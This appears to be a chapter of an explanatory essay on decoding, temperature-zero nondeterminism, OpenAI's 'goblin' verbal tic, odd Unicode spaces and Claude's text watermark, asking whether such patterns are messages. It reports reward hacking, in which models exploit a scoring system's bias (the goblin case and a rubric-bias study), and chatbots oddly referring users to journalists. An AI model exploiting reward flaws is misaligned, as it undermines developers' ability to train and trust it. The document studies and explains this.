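At temperatures above zero, the sampling program needs random numbers. It normally gets them from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic program that produces a sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. The sampling program divides the range from 0 to 1 among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities. At temperature 1, token 17 covers 0 to 0.665, token 7 covers 0.665 to 0.910, and token 23 covers the rest. If the generator produces 0.70, the program picks 7. At temperature 0.5, it would pick 17 for the same 0.70, because 17 then covers 0 to 0.867.

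Runs with the same seed should therefore produce the same text. In Hydari and Iqbal's argument, two runs with the same model, prompt and settings start with the same scores and so the same probabilities. The same seed gives them the same first random number, so they pick the same first token. Each later token also matches, because both runs continue from the same text with the same next random number. Greedy decoding doesn't need a seed. The argument assumes that the same text always produces exactly the same scores, which is often not true of commercial services.

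### A thousand copies of one answer

Suppose the reader who got ten 17s now uses a programming interface with the temperature set to zero, and gets 17 a thousand times. If the computation is deterministic, the other 999 answers had to match the first, so she has only one observation. Repeating it doesn't make it more likely to be a message.

Calculating the odds gives the same result. Say she thinks a 17 is three times as likely if there is a message as if there is none. The first 17 should then triple her odds that there is a message. Ten independent observations of that strength would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. But once she has the first answer, a replay is certain whether or not there is a message, so each replay multiplies the odds by 1, and after a thousand answers the odds have still only tripled.

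Replays reveal less about the model than ordinary sampling does. Ten sampled 17s suggest that the model gives 17 a high probability, while ten greedy 17s show only that no other token scored higher. If 17 scored 0.02 and the only two other candidates scored 0.01 and 0, their probabilities would be 33.7%, 33.3% and 33.0%, and greedy decoding would still return 17 every time. The replays are useful evidence that the service is deterministic, but that has nothing to do with whether the model is sending a message.

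A long, odd paragraph is no different, because two greedy runs on the same prompt would match whatever it said.

### Loops

Greedy decoding also produces repetition within a single answer. A model may start sensibly and then repeat the same sentence until it reaches its length limit. This can look like insistence or distress.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, measured how often a large version of GPT-2 repeated itself. For each decoding method, the model wrote 5,000 continuations of web document openings, each up to 200 tokens long. The researchers counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase of two or more tokens at least three times in a row. This happened in 73.66% of continuations under greedy decoding, 0.66% when sampling at temperature 0.9, and 0.22% when sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities.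 The rate in human text was 0.28%.

The loops continue because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable. Holtzman and colleagues found this for the vast majority of phrases they tested, including randomly chosen ones. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that, in most cases, even a single earlier repetition of a sentence raised the probability of another. Once repeating is the most probable continuation, greedy decoding keeps repeating until another continuation becomes more probable, whereas sampling will eventually pick something else.

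Loops became less common as models and their tuning data improved, but they returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested several open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. All of them looped at low temperatures. With greedy decoding, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on. In one answer, the small model kept restating how to form a two-letter word. When QwQ-32B continued that answer from just before the loop, it made substantial progress on the problem.

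Imperfect learning can cause this. Suppose the larger model takes the right next step 70% of the time and goes back over an earlier point 30% of the time. Going back is always possible, and the small model learns to do it 30% of the time. But it doesn't learn which of five possible next steps is right, so it splits the 70% evenly, giving each step 14%. Going back is now the most probable choice, so greedy decoding takes it, returns to much the same position, and takes it again.

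Training gives a model a moderate preference, and decoding at temperature zero turns that preference into an endless loop. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops in these experiments, but the small models' answers were still longer than the larger model's.

A loop can still be informative. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest. If a problem is equally likely to come from either group, learning whether the model looped gives an observer about 0.13 bits of information about which group it came from. The loop is therefore a cue to difficulty, regardless of what the repeated sentence is about.

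### Why services vary at temperature zero

Commercial services often return different texts for the same prompt at temperature zero. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) tested three commercial models at that setting, requesting an exercise plan 20 times for each of six cases. In 120 attempts each, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 120 different texts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 84 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 33. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeating the same prompt to gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs at temperature zero and 99% at 0.7.

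Rounding is part of the explanation. Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. A machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1230 + 4 to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1230 + 8 to 1240. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

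Such differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two greedy runs on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the model chose "know". In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose "have". Each run then continued from a different text, which can make the rest of the answers very different.

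Rounding doesn't explain why the order of addition would change from one request to the next. Yuan and colleagues say the order can change because a graphics chip runs many threads of calculation in parallel, and their scheduling can vary. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this account. It repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on such a chip and got exactly the same result each time. It also argues that a language model producing text typically uses no operation whose result depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

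Its own explanation is that a server processes many users' requests together, in batches. The programs that do the chip's arithmetic, called kernels, divide up a long sum in a way that depends partly on the size of the batch. With many requests, a kernel can leave each sum to one processor core. With few, it may split each sum among several cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of the additions. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no single user controls that set.

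Later work supports this account. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on fixed texts and recorded its most probable next token at 32,640 points. Running each text alone a second time changed no tokens. Running the texts in batches of 32 changed 62 tokens (0.19%), all at points where the top two scores differed by less than 0.05. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics, which suggests that the kernels added numbers in the same order for all three. The changes therefore seem to come from switching between a few fixed orders of addition rather than from random noise.

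Data from Yuan and colleagues, who varied the batch size and the type and number of chips, also fit this explanation. Across 12 set-ups, one reasoning model's accuracy on contest problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points with the usual 16-bit numbers and zero with more precise 32-bit numbers.

*Vosti* (2026) lists other ways, besides batching, that a server can change the order of addition, such as cutting a long prompt into pieces or reusing earlier calculations. Hydari and Iqbal add that a company may have updated the model. The counts for GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini can't show which of these causes were involved.

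### A thousand texts about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab tested its explanation by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", and the other differences came later.

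The company then replaced the kernels with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the new kernels, and 42 after some improvement.

Other developers soon adopted the idea. In September 2025 the makers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, announced their own version in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a Chinese open model, describes kernels of this kind with minimal loss of speed. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the fixed order still depends on the type of chip, so machines with different chips may give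 different answers.

### Information about the server

The 80 texts carry information about the state of the server. With the ordinary kernels and no sampling, the prompt and the sequence of batches together determine the text. The entropy of the text Y given the sequence of batches X, H(Y|X), is therefore zero, and the mutual information equals the whole entropy of the text. The reported counts put that entropy between 3.7 and 6.3 bits. By this measure, the answers about Feynman carry more information about the server than ten answers of "17" carry about anything.

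That information would be hard to use, because an observer would have to know which text goes with which batches. But Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Reproducibility* that an attacker might be able to learn about a provider's hardware, batch size or load from it. *Detent* (2026) describes another remedy, which borrows a rule from computer security and treats the state of the batch as information that must not influence the choice of kernel.

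The difference between "Queens" and "New York City" in answers about a physicist's birthplace is a cue to how busy the server is, not a signal, because nobody uses that difference to report server load.

An unexplained change in a chatbot's answers is no better evidence of a message than unexplained sameness, unless the answers change with the thing the message is supposed to be about. People who look for messages may still be as impressed by the eight exceptions as by the 992 matching answers, because a break in a long pattern seems deliberate.

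A regular change in a model's answers may come from server load. Suppose a user asks about Feynman every day and notices that the answer tends to differ at weekends. The server is probably less busy then, and smaller batches could produce this pattern. To support the conclusion that the model has moods, or that it is treating her differently, she would have to find the same difference with the load held constant.

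Ordinary users can't hold the load constant, but they can judge which answers are likely to be sensitive to it. Fu and colleagues ran the same prompts 50 times alongside varying other requests and compared the token probabilities. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. This follows from the formula for temperature. With two candidate tokens at temperature 1, a small change in the gap between their scores changes a token's probability p by about p(1 − p) times that change. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5, but about 0.0004, roughly 600 times smaller, at 0.9996, the probability that the tuned gemma-3-4b gave to 17. Almost any change in load will therefore leave a strongly favoured token in first place, but it may change which of two nearly equally likely phrases the model chooses.

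The Feynman experiment removed the effect of load by making the arithmetic independent of it. All 1,000 answers that the model gave to that prompt were then identical. If something else inside the model had also been changing the text from one request to the next, some of the answers should still have differed.

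## Goblins in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

The small differences between the answers about Feynman came from server load, which users can't see. The word "goblin" is harder to dismiss, because its frequency in ChatGPT's answers varied with a setting that users chose.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how the company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include them in the check. "Goblin" had become 175% more frequent since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%.

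OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. We can infer from a 175% rise that something changed, but not what, and a word may be common for a good reason. As *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out, technical terms often need repeating, so a count means little unless it is compared with text that has a similar purpose.

A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise, which users also noticed. The habit drew wider attention in late April 2026, when OpenAI released the standing instructions for Codex, its coding tool, which could now run on the new GPT-5.5. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instructions twice prohibited the model from mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

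Before OpenAI explained the ban, a writer for Gizmodo considered whether the creatures it named were canary words, which a company plants in a model's instructions to detect attempts to manipulate the model. He doubted it, because planted words would probably be more random than a list of animals and monsters.

### Tracing the word to a reward

ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, each with its own instructions to the model. The instructions for "Nerdy" called for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor who would undercut pretension with playful language. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.4's mentions of creatures, it found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The company reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly.

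OpenAI suspected that something in the training was amplifying the word "goblin", because it had become more frequent from one model to the next. The clustering alone could have been because a model told to be playful will use more playful metaphors, and people who chose Nerdy may also have asked more often about fantasy games.

OpenAI suspected reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. It used Codex to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to be higher for answers with either word in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

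Both answers in each comparison responded to the same task, so a taste for fantasy games among Nerdy users can't explain the result. A reward unaffected by mentions of creatures would have favoured them in about half of the datasets by chance. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores, so outsiders can't judge how strong the preference was. Even a weak preference may have been enough, since training for the highest average reward can turn a tiny advantage into a near-certainty, as with the favourite numbers.

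The comparison also does not show whether the reward responded to the word itself. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways, and the scoring system may have favoured that playfulness. The word would still have become more common in much the same way, because training strengthens whatever a highly rated answer contains. OpenAI also does not explain why the creature was so often a goblin rather than, say, a wizard.

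Experiments support the general mechanism. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers deliberately biased a scoring system towards certain wording, and the models they trained exploited the bias on both datasets. A bias towards a certain tone did not have this effect on one dataset, and a bias towards a certain format did not on the other.

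### How the word spread

The reward explained the goblins under Nerdy, but users without the Nerdy instructions were getting them too. OpenAI tracked the rate of creature words during training, both with and without those instructions. The rate without them was much lower, but the two rose by nearly the same proportion, so if one doubled, the other roughly doubled too. OpenAI had applied the reward only under Nerdy, but the same weights produce the answers in every setting, and nothing in the training method confines a change to the setting where it was rewarded.

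Retraining could then spread the word further, because developers often reuse a model's own answers as training examples. If the reward makes goblins more common, more of the reused answers contain them, and the next round of training teaches the word directly, without any reward. OpenAI searched the example answers for GPT-5.5 and found many with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, which a count of animal names alone would not have shown.

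OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4's answers dropped. Based on the published shares, total mentions would have fallen by about 66% if former Nerdy users then got answers mentioning goblins only as often as everyone else.

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so removing the setting from the product came too late to prevent this. The instruction in Codex was a stopgap that suppressed the word without removing the model's tendency to use it. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone can compare the two versions. Gizmodo reported that a Google employee searched his logs of agents running on GPT-5.5 outside Codex and found that at least one had used "goblin" several times in a day.

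Some of the evidence from this period was weaker. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of keyboard characters and got something that looked more like a goblin. But people who had been hearing about goblins for weeks were likely to see one in a bad drawing.

For later models, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Doing both makes sense as a repair, but if those models used fewer creature words, the decline alone would not show how much each change had contributed. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in the reward.

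Outside researchers Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested part of the account on small open models in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained the models on example answers to ordinary requests, without using rewards. Every example answer mentioned a goblin, and the researchers varied the instructions that came before each request. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned a goblin after training.

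| Training on goblin answers | Under the persona used in training | Under other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| With no persona | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With a persona | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no persona, then with a persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training for the first row used no persona, so that row's middle column gives the rate under the personas used for the other two rows.

Training under a persona alone left the habit of mentioning goblins almost entirely confined to that persona. In a separate run with the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy instructions, the gap in goblin mentions between that setting and the others was also large, at 61.9 percentage points. The habit spread only in models that had already learned to mention goblins without a persona, where further training under a persona raised the rate under other instructions from 46.4% to 68.0%.

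These results suggest that a habit trained in one setting doesn't always spread to others. They fit OpenAI's account if its models already used the word occasionally in ordinary conversation before the Nerdy reward reinforced it. That is plausible, since the company says the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1. But OpenAI's models are far larger, and reinforcement learning may spread habits differently from training on examples.

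Zhao and colleagues also tried a remedy. When they trained one small model under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 39.4% of its answers under other instructions. When they added a training penalty for changing the answers the model gave without any instructions, the rate fell to 4.5%.

### What one goblin tells an observer

Suppose someone posts a passage from ChatGPT online, from the time when Nerdy was still available, and a stranger wants to know whether the author had chosen that setting. Before reading it, she should put the probability at 2.5%, or odds of 1 to 39. From OpenAI's shares, she can calculate how much more frequent "goblin" was under Nerdy than elsewhere:

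(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

If the passage mentions a goblin, she should multiply her odds of Nerdy by 78, which makes them 2 to 1. The probability of Nerdy rises from 2.5% to about 67%. By the measure Skyrms uses for single signals, one mention carries about 4.7 bits of information in favour of Nerdy.

She would learn almost nothing from most passages, because they don't mention goblins. OpenAI reports shares and percentage changes, but not how often the word appears overall. If one response in a thousand mentioned a goblin, the word's presence or absence would convey an average of about 0.003 bits per response.

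So "goblin", like "distribute", was an artefact that carried information. Someone who suspected that the word meant "this is the Nerdy personality" would have been right that the word and the personality were correlated.

The word was still a cue to the setting rather than a signal of it. OpenAI was trying to reward a style and did not know that it was rewarding mentions of creatures. The user had picked the setting from a menu, so nobody needed the word to identify it. In GPT-5.5, the word became more frequent even though there was no Nerdy setting for it to indicate.

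Someone could object that reward is a kind of selection, and selection can produce a signal without anyone intending one, as it did with Skyrms's urns. The scoring system also resembles a receiver, since it evaluated each answer for nerdiness and gave higher marks to answers with goblins. On this view, training selected the word "goblin" because it carried information to the scoring system.

The objection is right that training selected the word for its effect on a scoring system, but that system did not need information about whether Nerdy was on. OpenAI applied the reward only under Nerdy, so every answer that received the reward had the same setting, and no answer could score higher by revealing the setting. In Skyrms's game, by contrast, a sender that used the same colour in both states would often fail.

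A reward for revealing the Nerdy setting would have had to encourage mentions of goblins under Nerdy and discourage them elsewhere. OpenAI's reward only encouraged them under Nerdy. The word's spread to ordinary conversations also supports the view that training did not select for revealing the setting, because each use there made the word a less reliable sign of Nerdy. Such selection would have worked against the spread, but the training OpenAI describes did nothing to stop it.

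The objection has more force if the supposed message is "this answer is playful". A goblin in a metaphor makes a sentence more playful, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. But Maynard Smith and Harper's standard also requires that the receiver's response evolved to make use of the signal. OpenAI describes no process that adjusted the scoring system because goblins had proved a good guide to playfulness. The scoring system favored goblins because of an accident in its design, which training exploited. A reader may still take a goblin as a sign of a light tone, as she would any joke, but that is the ordinary meaning of a playful metaphor and doesn't require a hidden code.

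### Referrals to a newsroom

Many users encountered the goblins separately, and many have also separately received the same odd advice. *ChatGPT Says 404 Media Is Tech Support for Huge Corporations* (Koebler, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Koebler's technology news site had received dozens of apparently AI-written tips over several months, many of them about routine technical problems. A man in Russia had lost his Instagram account, and someone else had no Verizon phone service. When the journalists began asking such people how they had found the site, all of them said a chatbot had recommended it. ChatGPT had also written the Russian man's email.

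This could happen without the senders knowing one another, because they brought similar problems to the same chatbot and it gave several of them similar advice. The Decoder reported a parallel case in which ChatGPT repeatedly told people in psychological distress or caught up in conspiracy theories to email Kashmir Hill, a reporter at the *New York Times*.

Nobody has traced the referrals to a cause, as OpenAI did with the goblins, and nobody knows how often they happen. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* (2026) notes that 404 Media reviewed only a small number of conversations and made no estimate. The people who emailed the site are also a one-sided sample, because those whom ChatGPT sent elsewhere had no reason to write. For *ChatGPT is giving people bizarre advice*, a Tom's Guide reporter asked about a locked Instagram account and an iPhone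 without service, and got ordinary troubleshooting with no mention of journalists. But ChatGPT referred the Russian man only after several exchanges, in which he had asked whether he could email Meta, so her shorter tests may have ended too early to produce a referral.

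## Odd spaces in ChatGPT text and the watermark in Claude text

OpenAI never meant its goblins to identify anything. In April 2025, though, the company Rumi Technologies suggested that OpenAI was deliberately marking some of its models' text with a kind of space that most readers can't tell from an ordinary one. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would mark the text of its Claude models and explained how. The odd spaces are easy to find with the right software, but nobody has shown that they convey anything. Readers see nothing unusual in text that carries Anthropic's mark, but someone with a secret key can use the mark to tell that Claude probably produced the text.

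### Narrow spaces in long answers

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number for computers to use, includes several kinds of space. The ordinary space is U+0020. The narrow no-break space, U+202F, is thinner and prevents a line break between the words on either side of it.

Aragon Research's commentary *Unseen Marks* says that Rumi found this character in text from o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that OpenAI had just released. It appeared mainly in long answers such as essays, and not in text from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI reportedly told Rumi that the characters were a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning", not a watermark. Both the finding and the reply are second-hand here, and the quoted reply doesn't explain how the training would have produced the spaces.

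OpenAI's history gave people some reason for suspicion. Willison (2024), in *4th August 2024*, discussed a *Wall Street Journal* story about a text watermark that OpenAI had built but not released. In an April 2023 OpenAI survey of ChatGPT users, 69% thought cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added a watermark and a rival did not. A suspicious reader could see those results as a motive for OpenAI to mark text secretly.

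Aragon Research claims that OpenAI deployed a text watermark and then backed away from it, but offers no evidence. The claim also fits poorly with a later report, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's New AI Watermark Arrives as EU Fines for Non-Compliance Reach €15M* (August 2026), which described OpenAI as still holding off on watermarking ChatGPT's text.

Aragon Research's better argument is that the spaces were placed too systematically to be random. However, typesetters also place spaces systematically. In *New ChatGPT Models Seem to Leave Watermarks on Text* (2025), a thread on the forum Hacker News about Rumi's post, commenters noticed that the spaces in Rumi's examples appeared in phrases such as "FY 2025", "$8.7 billion" and "Title I". A careful typesetter puts no-break spaces there to keep a number on the same line as the word it belongs to. One commenter granted that a human author would almost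 never do this.

A model could have learned this habit from well-typeset text, and training could then have strengthened it. The character is a single token in OpenAI's tokenizer, so a model can choose it like any other. If a scoring system gave higher scores to answers with polished typography, the spaces would have become more common, just as the goblins did. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini with large-scale reinforcement learning, according to the system card, the safety report published with the models. That fits the reported reply, but it doesn't show that this stage caused the spaces. The comparison of rewards that OpenAI used for the goblins could also test this explanation.

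Users later reported the character in GPT-5 as well. In *GPT-5 (non-reasoning) outputs U+202F (narrow no-break space) instead of normal spaces*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, Patrik complained that it was replacing ordinary spaces in headings, table headers and sometimes prose. Several Mac programs displayed it as a gap about a fifth as wide as a normal space, which made the text very hard to read. The character now appeared in old conversations that had never contained it, so OpenAI had probably changed something in the model or the service. Another user got rid of it by adding an instruction to his prompts.

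Typesetting explains these reports less well, because no typesetter would squeeze together the words of a heading. A secret watermark doesn't explain them well either, since anyone trying to hide a mark would avoid one that makes readers complain. Users in the thread guessed that U+202F got into the training data by mistake. Nobody from OpenAI confirmed or denied their guess there.

### What a message in the spaces would need

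The spaces are at best a cue to a text's origin, like the answer "distribute" to a request for " SolidGoldMagikarp". People rarely type U+202F, so a teacher who finds it in an essay has some reason to suspect a chatbot. The strength of that reason depends on how often the models produce the character and how often it gets into essays in other ways. One commenter on Hacker News pointed out that students' word processors may insert such spaces automatically.

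To carry a hidden message, the narrow spaces would have to vary while the words stay the same. If the model always follows the typesetter's rule, anyone who knows the rule can predict the position of every narrow space from the visible words, so the positions add no information to what the words already convey.

People have built channels of this kind. According to the Hacker News discussion, Tesla used space characters in internal emails to identify employees who leaked them. Each recipient's copy of such an email has the same words but a different pattern of spaces, so a leaked copy identifies who received it. An essay with 33 places that could each hold either kind of space would allow about 8.6 billion patterns, more than one for every person on Earth.

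So it was reasonable to consider whether the spaces were a watermark. Dathathri, See and colleagues, whose own watermark appears below, mention special Unicode characters as a known way of marking text. Anyone could remove such a mark with find-and-replace, but a company might accept that weakness. However, there is no evidence in these accounts that the spaces change with the user, the date, the topic or anything else someone might want to record. The cause of the spaces also remains unproven, because OpenAI's reported explanation is plausible but comes without data.

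### The law behind Claude's watermark

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a way that machines can detect. A company that ignores this duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers had until 2 December to make older systems comply. On 3 December, Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) reported that the duty now applied to every provider on the EU market.

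Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice are presumed to meet the requirement. Nearly 200 have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, but their progress on text has varied. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported that OpenAI was focusing mainly on images and audio. IBTimes UK attributed OpenAI's delay on text to worries about false positives and competition, similar to those raised in OpenAI's own survey three years earlier.

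Anthropic announced its text watermark on 11 August. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* describes the confusion that followed, especially among academics, some of whom asked whether the mark was made of zero-width characters and whether they could remove it with a search pattern. They expected something like the odd spaces. Three days later, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explained that the mark lies in the choice of words and that the company adds no hidden characters or anything else to the text.

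### A key in place of the dice

In Anthropic's example, a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey", and it hardly matters which. A random number normally determines the choice, but with the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it.

The choices still look random. Claude may write "overcast" in one sentence and "grey" in the next, because the preceding words differ. The method also doesn't push Claude towards words it would hardly ever use for a grey sky, such as "nubilous".

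Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of π instead of rolling a die. The game feels the same to them. But someone who has a record of the moves and suspects they came from π can check them against the digits.

The idea goes back to Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who proposed a similar scheme in 2022 while working at OpenAI. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind and described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). Google was already using SynthID-Text for its Gemini chatbot in 2024.

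### A tournament between words

In SynthID-Text, the sampling program first combines the key with the last four tokens of the text. It puts them through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. That number is the seed for the next token.

The seed then gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament. The scores would look like coin flips to anyone without the key.

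The program now draws candidates for the next word according to the model's ordinary probabilities. Three rounds require eight candidates, and the same word can be drawn more than once. In each round, the program pairs the candidates at random and keeps the word in each pair with the higher score for that round, breaking ties at random. The last remaining word becomes the next word.

For example, suppose the eight candidates for the weather sentence are "grey" four times, "overcast" twice, and "windy" and "damp" once each, with these scores:

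| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| overcast | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| windy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| damp | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first round, "overcast" beats "grey", "grey" meets another "grey", "windy" beats "grey", and "overcast" beats "damp". In the second, "grey" beats "overcast" and "windy" beats "overcast". In the final, "grey" beats "windy" by 1 to 0, so the program writes "grey". If the four tokens before the gap were different, the scores would be different and another word might win.

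Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds. That would require more than a billion candidates per token, so they also describe a faster calculation for such cases.

The tournament favours high scores without favouring any word in the long run. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely in a single round, and only "grey" has a score of 1. "Grey" wins unless both candidates are "overcast", which happens a quarter of the time, so its chance rises from 50% to 75%. After other preceding words, the scores are reversed and "overcast" has the 75% chance. Over many seeds, each word still comes up half the time.

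To look for the mark, a detector recomputes the seed at every position from the key and the preceding tokens, looks up the scores of the token that actually stands there, and averages them:

Score = (1 / mT) Σ_t Σ_ℓ g_ℓ(x_t, r_t)

Here T is the number of tokens, m is the number of rounds, and g_ℓ(x_t, r_t) is the score in round ℓ of token x_t under the seed r_t. Detection requires the text and the key, but not the prompt or the model. The average score should be about 0.5 for text written without the key, because its author could not have known which tokens would score well, and higher for text written with it.

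How much more depends on how free the model's choices were. In one round, if the two candidates are the same word, its average score is 0.5. If they differ, the winner's average score is 0.75, since at least one of two coin flips comes up 1 three times in four. The expected score is therefore

0.5 + 0.25 × (the probability that the two candidates differ)

For two equally likely words this comes to 0.625, but if one word has a probability of 0.99, it is only 0.505. For the tuned gemma-3-4b, which chose 17 with probability 0.9996, it would be 0.5002, so its choice of 17 could hardly carry a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues list mode collapse among the things that can weaken the watermark. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely word, so it leaves no choice to mark.

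### Seventy-five matches in a hundred

Suppose a simplified detector checks 100 places in a text where either of two words would have worked equally well, and the key favours one of them at each place. A person who has never seen the key will match it about 50 times. The standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation around that average, is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so most unmarked texts will have between 40 and 60 matches.

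A program that follows the key as in the one-round tournament will match it about 75 times. That is five standard deviations above 50, and unmarked text would score that high about once in 3.5 million tries.

With only ten places, the same rate is weak evidence of a watermark. Unmarked text would average 5 matches with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so eight matches are less than two standard deviations above the average. About one unmarked text in 18 would have eight or more matches.

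Each match is 1.5 times as likely in a marked text as in an unmarked one (75% versus 50%), and each failure to match is half as likely (25% versus 50%). Multiplying together the factors for every match and failure gives the whole text's effect on the odds that it is marked.

| Places with a choice | Matches | Chance of at least that many without the key | Odds of a watermark multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
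| 10 | 8 | 1 in 18 | 6 |
| 40 | 30 | 1 in 900 | 187 |
| 100 | 75 | 1 in 3.5 million | 480,000 |

The matches add up because each choice has its own seed and so counts as a separate observation, unlike the thousand greedy copies of one answer. A phrase repeated within an answer would not count separately, because the same four tokens always give the same seed. SynthID-Text therefore samples normally when those four tokens have already served as a seed in that answer. Otherwise, the same bias would apply each time they recurred, which can make the text repeat in a loop.

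Whoever runs the detector has to decide how many matches are enough to flag a text. If she requires 75, she will almost never accuse an innocent writer, but she will miss about 45% of the marked texts, because 75 is their average. If she requires 65, she will catch about 99% of them and wrongly flag one unmarked text in 570. A university that checked 10,000 honest essays with a threshold of 65 would accuse about 18 students.

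### Anthropic as the sender

The watermark is a message in the sense that its detection score depends on whether a program using Anthropic's key chose the words. Anthropic built it so that a detector could be used to check this, which makes it a signal and not just a cue. The odd spaces are not known to be a message in this sense.

The sender is Anthropic, not Claude. According to Anthropic, the watermark only changes the source of the randomness that picks among the model's words. The model supplies the same probabilities as before and has no part in deciding which words match the key. As with Grice's traffic light, the purpose lies in the design, and no one at Anthropic means anything by a particular "grey".

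The message also has only two possible values, so it can convey at most 1 bit, however long the text is. A love poem and a tax summary from Claude carry the same message. It is as constant across Claude's marked texts as the ten 17s, and it is informative only because other texts lack it.

An operator could extend the message to identify the customer by giving each customer a different key. Anthropic says that it doesn't do this and that neither the mark nor the key contains anything about a user, an organisation or a conversation. People without the key can't read the mark, so they can't check this themselves.

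A reader looking for repeated features would probably notice ones that have nothing to do with the watermark. Anthropic mentions that AI models often use the word "quietly" and sentences that deny one thing in order to assert another. These patterns are artefacts that serve as cues. A person can learn to notice them, and commercial detection services, which don't have the watermark key, rely partly on patterns like these.

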